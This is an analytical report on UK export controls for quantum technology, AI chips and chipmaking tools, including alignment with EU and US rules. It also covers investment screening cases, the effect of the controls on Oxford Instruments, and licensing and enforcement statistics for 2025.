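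The American rule requires a licence for every destination, but an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lets exporters send an item without one to a country that has adopted equivalent controls on that item. The Bureau keeps a table of eligible items and countries, so a country that controls quantum computers but not 3D printers can qualify for quantum computers only. RUSI, a defence think tank in London, found the UK listed under all the exceptions for quantum technology. Eligibility depends on equivalent technical parameters, so moving the British entries to a new list in 2025 should not have affected the UK's eligibility.

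An American company can therefore send a controlled quantum refrigerator to Oxford under the exception, while a British company sending one to Boston registers for an open general licence. Where the exception does not apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will approve licence applications for exports to a group of close partners and deny those for countries such as China and Russia, and it decides other cases individually. The UK entries contain no such presumptions.

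Under American "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The UK has no general equivalent, so a Chinese researcher in Bristol can usually see controlled designs without an export licence, though visa and research rules may still apply.

The Bureau worried that strict deemed-export rules would be "devastating" for quantum research, since temporary residents earn more than half of the relevant US degrees. It therefore issued a general licence that lets employers share quantum technology with nationals of countries such as China if they report it every year. For GAAFET technology, a similar licence covers only people who were already employees or contractors when the rule took effect.

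### AI chips

The 900 series contains no AI chips. The United States has controlled them separately since October 2022, when it set thresholds of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) and 600 gigabytes a second for transfers to and from other chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both thresholds. The UK's 2024 entry closely follows the US wording, including the separate treatment of analogue processors, but raises the TPP threshold to 6,000.

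By then the United States had abandoned the transfer-rate test. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by selling China chips with slower links, such as the H800. The revised American rule, in effect from November 2023, removed the test and added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now met the main American threshold if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A second, lower tier covered some weaker chips. The density test makes it harder to get around the rule by combining many small but advanced chips. Nvidia's L4, for instance, has a TPP of about 1,940 and an area of about 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.6. It meets the American threshold with less than a third of the TPP the UK requires.

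For more than a year, British law did not list the H800, the chip whose release had helped persuade the United States to change its test. The UK removed its transfer-rate condition in May 2025 but did not add a density test or lower its threshold to the US level of 4,800. An A100, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, is still above the US limit but below the UK one.

The UK entry applies worldwide, whereas the American chip rules concentrate on China and other countries of concern. The United States published a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences almost worldwide, but announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200. American chip policy has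 changed direction often, so these figures need checking before any sale.

The American rules also apply to some goods made abroad. A chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if its manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment, even if the chip never enters the United States. A British reseller shipping such a chip to China may therefore need permission from both the UK and US governments. UK export law has no comparable rule for goods made abroad with British tools and shipped between other countries.

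### Chipmaking tools

The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 focused on chipmaking machines, which the UK's 2024 list barely covered. The two countries had more at stake than the UK. According to Akin Gump, their companies together had over 99% of the world market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019.

The Wassenaar list already covered the most advanced machines, which use EUV light, but missed the generation before. It included machines with light of a shorter wavelength than 193 nanometres, or able to print features of 45 nanometres or less by this formula:

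smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. An immersion machine, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, uses 193-nanometre light and reaches a numerical aperture of 1.35. The result is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is just outside the limit. Manufacturers can expose the same layer several times to print much finer patterns, so these machines can still help make advanced chips.

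In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for immersion machines that align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older types of machine made only by the Dutch company ASML, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which draws on a European Parliament research briefing. The Dutch government brought these machines under its own licensing system in September 2024, so ASML now applied to it for licences instead of to the US government. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

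Japan's 23 items, which included tools for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment and etching, covered more kinds of equipment than the first Dutch list. In September 2024 Japan added quantum computers, cryogenic chips, scanning electron microscopes and GAAFET technology, which brought its controls closer to the British list. It added more chip-related items in May 2025. Unlike the United States, neither Japan nor the Netherlands restricts its citizens' support for advanced chip factories in China.

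The US government has also used exemptions to encourage allies to regulate their own companies. When it extended its controls to more foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands, the UK and some thirty other countries.

The UK's 2024 Regulations controlled EUV masks and two kinds of etching tool but placed no general control on lithography or deposition equipment. The lack of a general lithography control mattered little because the UK has no manufacturer to rival ASML, but British factories do make deposition tools, so that gap mattered more in practice.

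### The EU list and the British move of December 2025

Because goods move freely within the EU, a buyer could get around one member's national list by moving an item to a member that did not control it and exporting it from there. The EU regulation partly addressed this by letting members require a licence for items on another member's published national list if there were concerns about the end use. But WorldECR reports that more than half of member states had additional controls by 2025, and that the Commission feared an "incoherent patchwork".

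The Commission had said that it could not legally create EU-wide controls independently of the international regimes, except for surveillance technology, because most of the regimes' members are states and not the EU itself. In 2025 it nevertheless added items that Wassenaar had not agreed. The official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the changes as reflecting "decisions and commitments by Member States" within the regimes and "export control arrangements". The commitments are probably the justification, since members had promised to control these items even though Russia prevented a formal decision.

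The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September. The European Parliament had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 15 November. It put items without Wassenaar agreement in a separate 500 series, the first such group in the EU list. On 24 November the Netherlands revised its national measures to take account of the EU entries, backdating the changes to 15 November. Some national controls remained, so the new list reduced the differences between member states' controls but did not eliminate them.

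Britain followed the EU within weeks. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) gave exporters advance notice on 7 November, before the EU list took effect. On 16 December, the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025 (SI 2025/1197) replaced the three PL entries with 500 series entries.

The stated aim was to keep Great Britain in line with Northern Ireland, but the change also filled most of the gap in chipmaking tools. According to the Export Control Joint Unit, the Regulations added six entries that had no PL predecessor:

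- lithography equipment (3B501.f);
- deposition equipment for making chips (3B501.n);
- equipment for epitaxial growth, which builds up crystal layers on a wafer (3B501.a.4);
- pellicles for EUV lithography, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask (3B501.m);
- electronic assemblies containing chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture (3A502.i);
- powders of high-entropy and heat-resistant alloys (1C513).

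The first four largely overlap with the Dutch rules of 2023. Controls that the Netherlands adopted after talks with the US government therefore entered UK law through the EU, more than two years later.

The new arrangement also makes the UK less likely to introduce controls before the EU. In 2024 the UK acted before the EU as a whole and could write its own text. Now each addition to the EU's 500 series applies automatically in Northern Ireland, and Great Britain must either copy it or accept two different lists within the UK. Ministers can still add national entries to Schedule 3, as they did in 2024, but the policy of avoiding divergence gives them a reason to wait for the EU.

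## The controls in UK economic security policy and their effect on exporters

UK export controls apply only when goods, software or know-how leave the country. The UK has separate laws and procedures to address the risks of foreign investors buying companies that make controlled items and visiting researchers learning how to make them. It also subsidises some of the industries whose exports it restricts.

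### Buying the company, joining the laboratory

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block acquisitions, undo them or attach conditions. One case concerned FTDI, a Glasgow company that designs chips that connect devices over USB. A Chinese consortium paid $414 million for 80.2% of it in December 2021, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese consortium forced to sell UK chipmaker FTDI in national security crackdown* (2026). The Act took effect a month later but covers deals as far back as November 2020. The government opened a review in November 2023 and ordered the consortium to sell its stake a year later.

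According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Challenging Final Orders Under the NSIA*, ministers worried that someone might use FTDI's technology in ways that harmed national security, and that the owner might use its position to threaten critical infrastructure that relied on FTDI's products. The 2024 Regulations would have done little to address either risk, because ordinary USB chips are far below the thresholds for AI chips, and an owner can cause disruption by withholding goods, which needs no export licence.

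The consortium challenged the order in court. It failed to get the order suspended in January 2025, and the full hearing followed in May, according to Mr Justice Butcher in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. The High Court rejected the challenge on 25 July, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions*. That was more than three and a half years after the purchase, so the order probably did more to protect FTDI's future technology than the designs it already had.

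The Act can also keep a capability in the country. In December 2025 ministers let the American company Quantum Design International buy Oxford NanoScience, which makes dilution refrigerators for quantum computers. Under the conditions in the UK government's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025), the company must keep its ability to develop and produce the refrigerators in the UK and continue supplying and servicing them for government projects. Export licensing can block exports of the refrigerators but cannot require a company to build them for British laboratories.

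Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), students and researchers from most countries need a certificate before they work on certain sensitive subjects at a UK university. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Japan, South Korea and four other countries are exempt. The government approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and rejected 1,343, or about 4% of student applications and 7% of researcher applications. The scheme partly makes up for the UK's lack of a "deemed export" rule.

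End-use controls cover unlisted goods, and officials used them to stop 77 shipments at the border in 2025. Outward investment is harder to control. A British company that builds a chip laboratory abroad may pass on skills without exporting anything on a list. In a written statement to Parliament, Oliver Dowden (2024), then Deputy Prime Minister, said evidence of this risk was scarce and promised a year of work on it. He added that the 2021 Act already let ministers intervene in some outward deals.

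### Strategies for growth and promises to consult

The 2024 Regulations followed two 2023 government strategies to grow the semiconductor and quantum industries. The National Semiconductor Strategy, published in May, came with up to £1 billion over ten years. It also committed the government to work with business on expanding export controls to sensitive emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *New export controls*. The quantum strategy aimed for a "quantum enabled economy by 2033" and mentioned investment screening, export controls and guidance for the industry.

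On 18 April 2024, less than three weeks after the Regulations took effect, Dowden gave a speech on economic security at Chatham House, a London think tank. He said the UK needed to "tighten our controls", but in a way that let trade and investment "flow as freely as possible". The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Deputy prime minister calls for boost to economic defences* also records his promise not to "decouple" from the world economy. The employers' body CBI (2024) welcomed the attempt to balance security with trade and investment.

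Dowden announced that the Department for Business and Trade would shortly consult on export controls for emerging technologies. *Deputy Prime Minister delivers speech on Economic Security at Chatham House* (2024), from the technology trade body techUK, notes an accompanying admission that the system had "posed challenges" to a small number of exporters. The timing of the announcement was awkward because the government had just legislated on emerging technologies without consulting.

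The Conservatives lost office in July 2024. The Labour government published a National Security Strategy in June 2025 and organises its economic security policy under the headings "Protect", "Promote" and "Partner". A parliamentary committee found gaps in the strategy's plans for delivery, funding and oversight. The government acknowledged this finding in its reply, published in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *First Special Report* (2026). By mid-2026 the government was also seeking views on new powers to counter economic pressure from abroad, which is a different problem from the loss of technology.

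### Was it right not to consult?

The Department for Business and Trade said it did not consult on the 2024 Regulations because the threat to national security was significant and no other policy would achieve the same result. It did not prepare a full impact assessment because it expected a low burden on business overall, although it expected a "higher impact" on a small number of quantum companies. It declined to exempt small businesses because that would have undermined the controls, and it left out a review clause because, it said, the Regulations had no "discernible economic impact".

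Exporters had only 20 days to prepare for the changes, which the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) announced on 12 March, according to Photonics UK's *UK export control updates impacting photonics*. Parliament did not need to vote on the Regulations because they followed the negative procedure, under which an instrument becomes law unless one of the Houses objects in time. The UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) shows that a Lords scrutiny committee made no comment on 26 March and that the procedure ended on 7 May, more than five weeks after the controls began. The Business and Trade Committee was still establishing its role in scrutinising export controls, which a specialist committee had previously examined. Nusrat Ghani (2024), the minister who signed the Regulations, wrote to the Business and Trade Committee's chair about this on 19 March.

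The government had reasonable grounds for its approach. A long public consultation would have given foreign buyers time to place orders before the controls took effect. British companies could also have changed little through consultation, because the UK had promised its partners to implement the controls and most of the figures came from a shared text. If the UK's list had differed from those of its allies, British companies might have lost the benefit of the American licence exception.

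The government could already use end-use controls against the most worrying sales, so the new controls were less urgent. A consultation can improve a law's wording even when its purpose is settled. In May 2025 the government had to rewrite the chip entry's definition of bit length and drop its transfer-rate test. Chip designers could have pointed out both problems in a short technical consultation, in confidence if necessary.

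The government held a 12-week consultation on changes to another set of national security rules, those for investment screening, including their definitions of semiconductors and AI, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister* (2026). Those definitions determine which deals companies must report, so announcing changes early does not give anyone a chance to ship equipment before controls take effect. Even so, the consultation makes it harder to argue that the government cannot consult on national security measures.

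The Department's reasoning on impact is weaker, because a cost that is negligible for the economy can still be serious for the few companies that bear it, and the Department knew which sector they were in. The law firm Stephenson Harwood contrasts the lack of an impact assessment with the billions of pounds the government had pledged to quantum technology. Even a short assessment could have estimated how many sales would need a licence and how many would be covered by an open licence. Without one, there is no official baseline for measuring the effect of the controls.

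### Oxford Instruments before and after the list

The best evidence of how export restrictions have affected a British exporter comes from the accounts of Oxford Instruments, which owned the refrigerator maker NanoScience until 2025. The accounts show large losses from the restrictions, but most of these came before the 2024 Regulations.

Oxford Instruments reported licence delays in its *Half-year report for the six months ended 30 September 2022* (2022). In April 2023 it reported more refusals by the UK government, although its revenue from China had held steady (Oxford Instruments, 2023). By November it was turning to Chinese customers in less restricted fields, according to its *Announcement of half-year results for the six months to 30 September 2023* (2023).

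The heaviest losses came in the financial year that ended on 31 March 2024, the day before the new controls took effect. Oxford Instruments' *Announcement of full-year results for the 12 months to 31 March 2024* (2024) records that the company removed about £23 million of Chinese orders from its books, equal to 5% of that year's orders. About £13 million of this came from the division that included quantum equipment. The company stopped selling quantum products commercially in China, and because customers order these systems long in advance, it could not fill the empty production slots in time. The quantum business made a loss and cut jobs.

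Oxford Instruments attributed the cancelled orders to both licence refusals and its own decision to leave the Chinese quantum market, but did not give the legal grounds for the refusals. The most likely ground for refusing the refrigerators is the military end-use control, which the government had widened in May 2022, a few months before the company first reported delays. Some of the other cancelled orders may have been for equipment that was already on a control list. The company may also have withdrawn early because it expected the new list, in which case the 2024 Regulations caused a small part of the loss.

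The following financial year coincided with the first twelve months of the new controls. In November 2024, Oxford Instruments (2024) said it had rebuilt the quantum order book and made its first deliveries to a major technology customer. Oxford Instruments (2025) reported that NanoScience ended the year with revenue of about £59 million and an adjusted operating profit of £1 million when it announced an agreement to sell the business for £60 million.

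This recovery does not show that the list was harmless, because NanoScience had already given up its Chinese quantum sales and an open licence covered its main allied markets. A smaller company selling to South Korea or India in 2024 could have faced a greater change. No comparable accounts show what happened to such firms.

The visible effect on universities is extra checking. After the list changed in December 2025, the University of Manchester's *Changes to Export Control Regulations* (2026) asked researchers to review their own projects and those of their visitors and students, especially any they had previously judged to be below a threshold or not listed. These reviews take time, but they do not show that researchers have abandoned projects.

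### Trade with China

Oxford Instruments' revenue from China grew by 18% at constant exchange rates in the six months to September 2023, even as the company moved away from restricted products. It still sold equipment there for battery research and materials analysis. For this exporter, the policy restricted sensitive products without closing the whole market, much as Dowden described it.

The Labour government has taken a similar approach. It says its licensing decisions for China in 2025 were consistent with that year's "China audit", a review of relations which noted that China and Hong Kong together were the UK's third-largest trading partner. In early 2025 it warned exporters that goods sent to China, Hong Kong or Macau had a higher risk of reaching Russia in breach of sanctions.

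In May 2025, senior ECJU officials met China's Ministry of Commerce in Beijing for the Export Control Working Group. The two sides discussed their procedures and priorities, and issues of particular concern to British exporters. HM Government reports better understanding but no agreement to relax controls. The UK tightened its control on AI chips the same month.

In June 2026, MPs were still questioning how the government coordinates trade and national security in its policy towards China. The Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) records their hearing with trade minister Chris Bryant.

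### Licensing and enforcement in 2025

ECJU made 15,010 decisions on standard individual export licences (SIELs) in 2025, issuing 10,414 licences and refusing 501. In another 2,865 cases, almost one in five, it told the applicant the goods did not need a licence, which suggests that many exporters find the lists hard to apply or want official reassurance. Most of the remaining applications were withdrawn or stopped.

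The table gives the main reasons for refusing individual licences, including licences for trade between other countries. One refusal can have several reasons, so the columns do not add up to the number of refusals.

| Reason for refusal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use | 321 | 486 | 437 |
| Military end-use control on unlisted items | 447 | 296 | 194 |
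| National security of the UK and its allies | 175 | 180 | 113 |
| Weapons of mass destruction control on unlisted items | 77 | 33 | 34 |

Military end-use refusals fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, while diversion refusals rose and national security refusals fell. These figures do not clearly show whether the 2024 Regulations simply moved refusals from end-use controls to the control list, which would have reduced military end-use refusals and increased refusals for other reasons. Russia sanctions and other changes also affect the totals.

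The median processing time was 19 working days on LITE, the new online system that handled 87% of SIEL applications. ECJU completed 53% of LITE cases within 20 working days, against a target of 70%. An exporter may wait longer than the official figure, because the count restarts when the applicant amends the application and pauses while ECJU waits for information. HM Government attributes the delays partly to closer checks on emerging technologies, and also to the war in Ukraine, conflict in the Middle East and the change of computer system.

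None of these totals covers the 2024 controls alone. They include military equipment as well as dual-use items, and HM Government's annual report does not break them down by control entry. Readers can look for decisions under PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015 in the government's online database, which lets users compile their own reports. Comparisons over time may be unreliable because ECJU had trouble extracting complete data from LITE between early 2023 and early 2025, a period that includes the introduction of the new controls.

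A count of individual licences would miss most sales to close allies, which can go under an open general export licence. ECJU recorded 1,192 new registrations for such licences in 2025, but it does not yet publish figures on what exporters ship under any licence. The statistics also exclude orders that companies turned down because they expected a refusal.

In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs seized 172 shipments and agreed four settlements worth about £4.3 million in total. Prosecutors approved charges in two criminal cases, but there were no convictions that year. Courts convicted only two exporters between 2021 and 2025, one over chemicals for Pakistan and the other over military training equipment for Qatar. Four cases were awaiting trial, and investigations can take years, so the lack of convictions is weak evidence of whether exporters obey the 2024 controls.

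Inspections give a better indication of compliance with open licences. In 2025, ECJU carried out first inspections of 78 sites and found 19 non-compliant because of significant errors, such as using the wrong licence. The sites dealt in all kinds of controlled goods, but a failure rate of about a quarter matters for these controls because they rely heavily on open licences for trade with allies.

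### An "agile and effective" system?

In 2023 and 2024 ECJU led two internal government reviews. One examined the wider military end-use control, and the other examined whether export controls were keeping pace with emerging technologies. The government merged the reviews and completed them in summer 2025. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, agreed that the system was "agile and effective" at managing the risks from emerging technologies. It also called for closer work across government and with other countries, and for more guidance for the exporters most affected by the military end-use control. In response, ECJU began meeting companies and research organisations.

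HM Government published these conclusions without the evidence behind them. ECJU was also reviewing a system it runs. Its account describes the reviews as internal and does not mention the public consultation Dowden had promised.

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee judged economic security policy as a whole much more harshly, finding the current regime unfit for future challenges, according to a summary of its *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2025). The committee recommended new institutions and an Economic Security Bill. The debate record published by Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that in February 2026 its chair, Liam Byrne, told MPs the government had accepted four of its recommendations, partly accepted eleven and rejected ten. The government defended its existing arrangements, but the committee replied that they were fragmented and did not match what allies could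 do, according to a summary of the committee's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026).

The two verdicts can both be partly right, because the committee was judging investment, supply chains and defence against economic pressure as well as exports. Among the export controls, "agile" describes the end-use controls better than the list. Officials were refusing licences to Oxford Instruments well before the UK listed the company's most powerful refrigerators. The UK listed quantum computers before the United States did, but its outdated test for AI chips stayed in force for more than a year.
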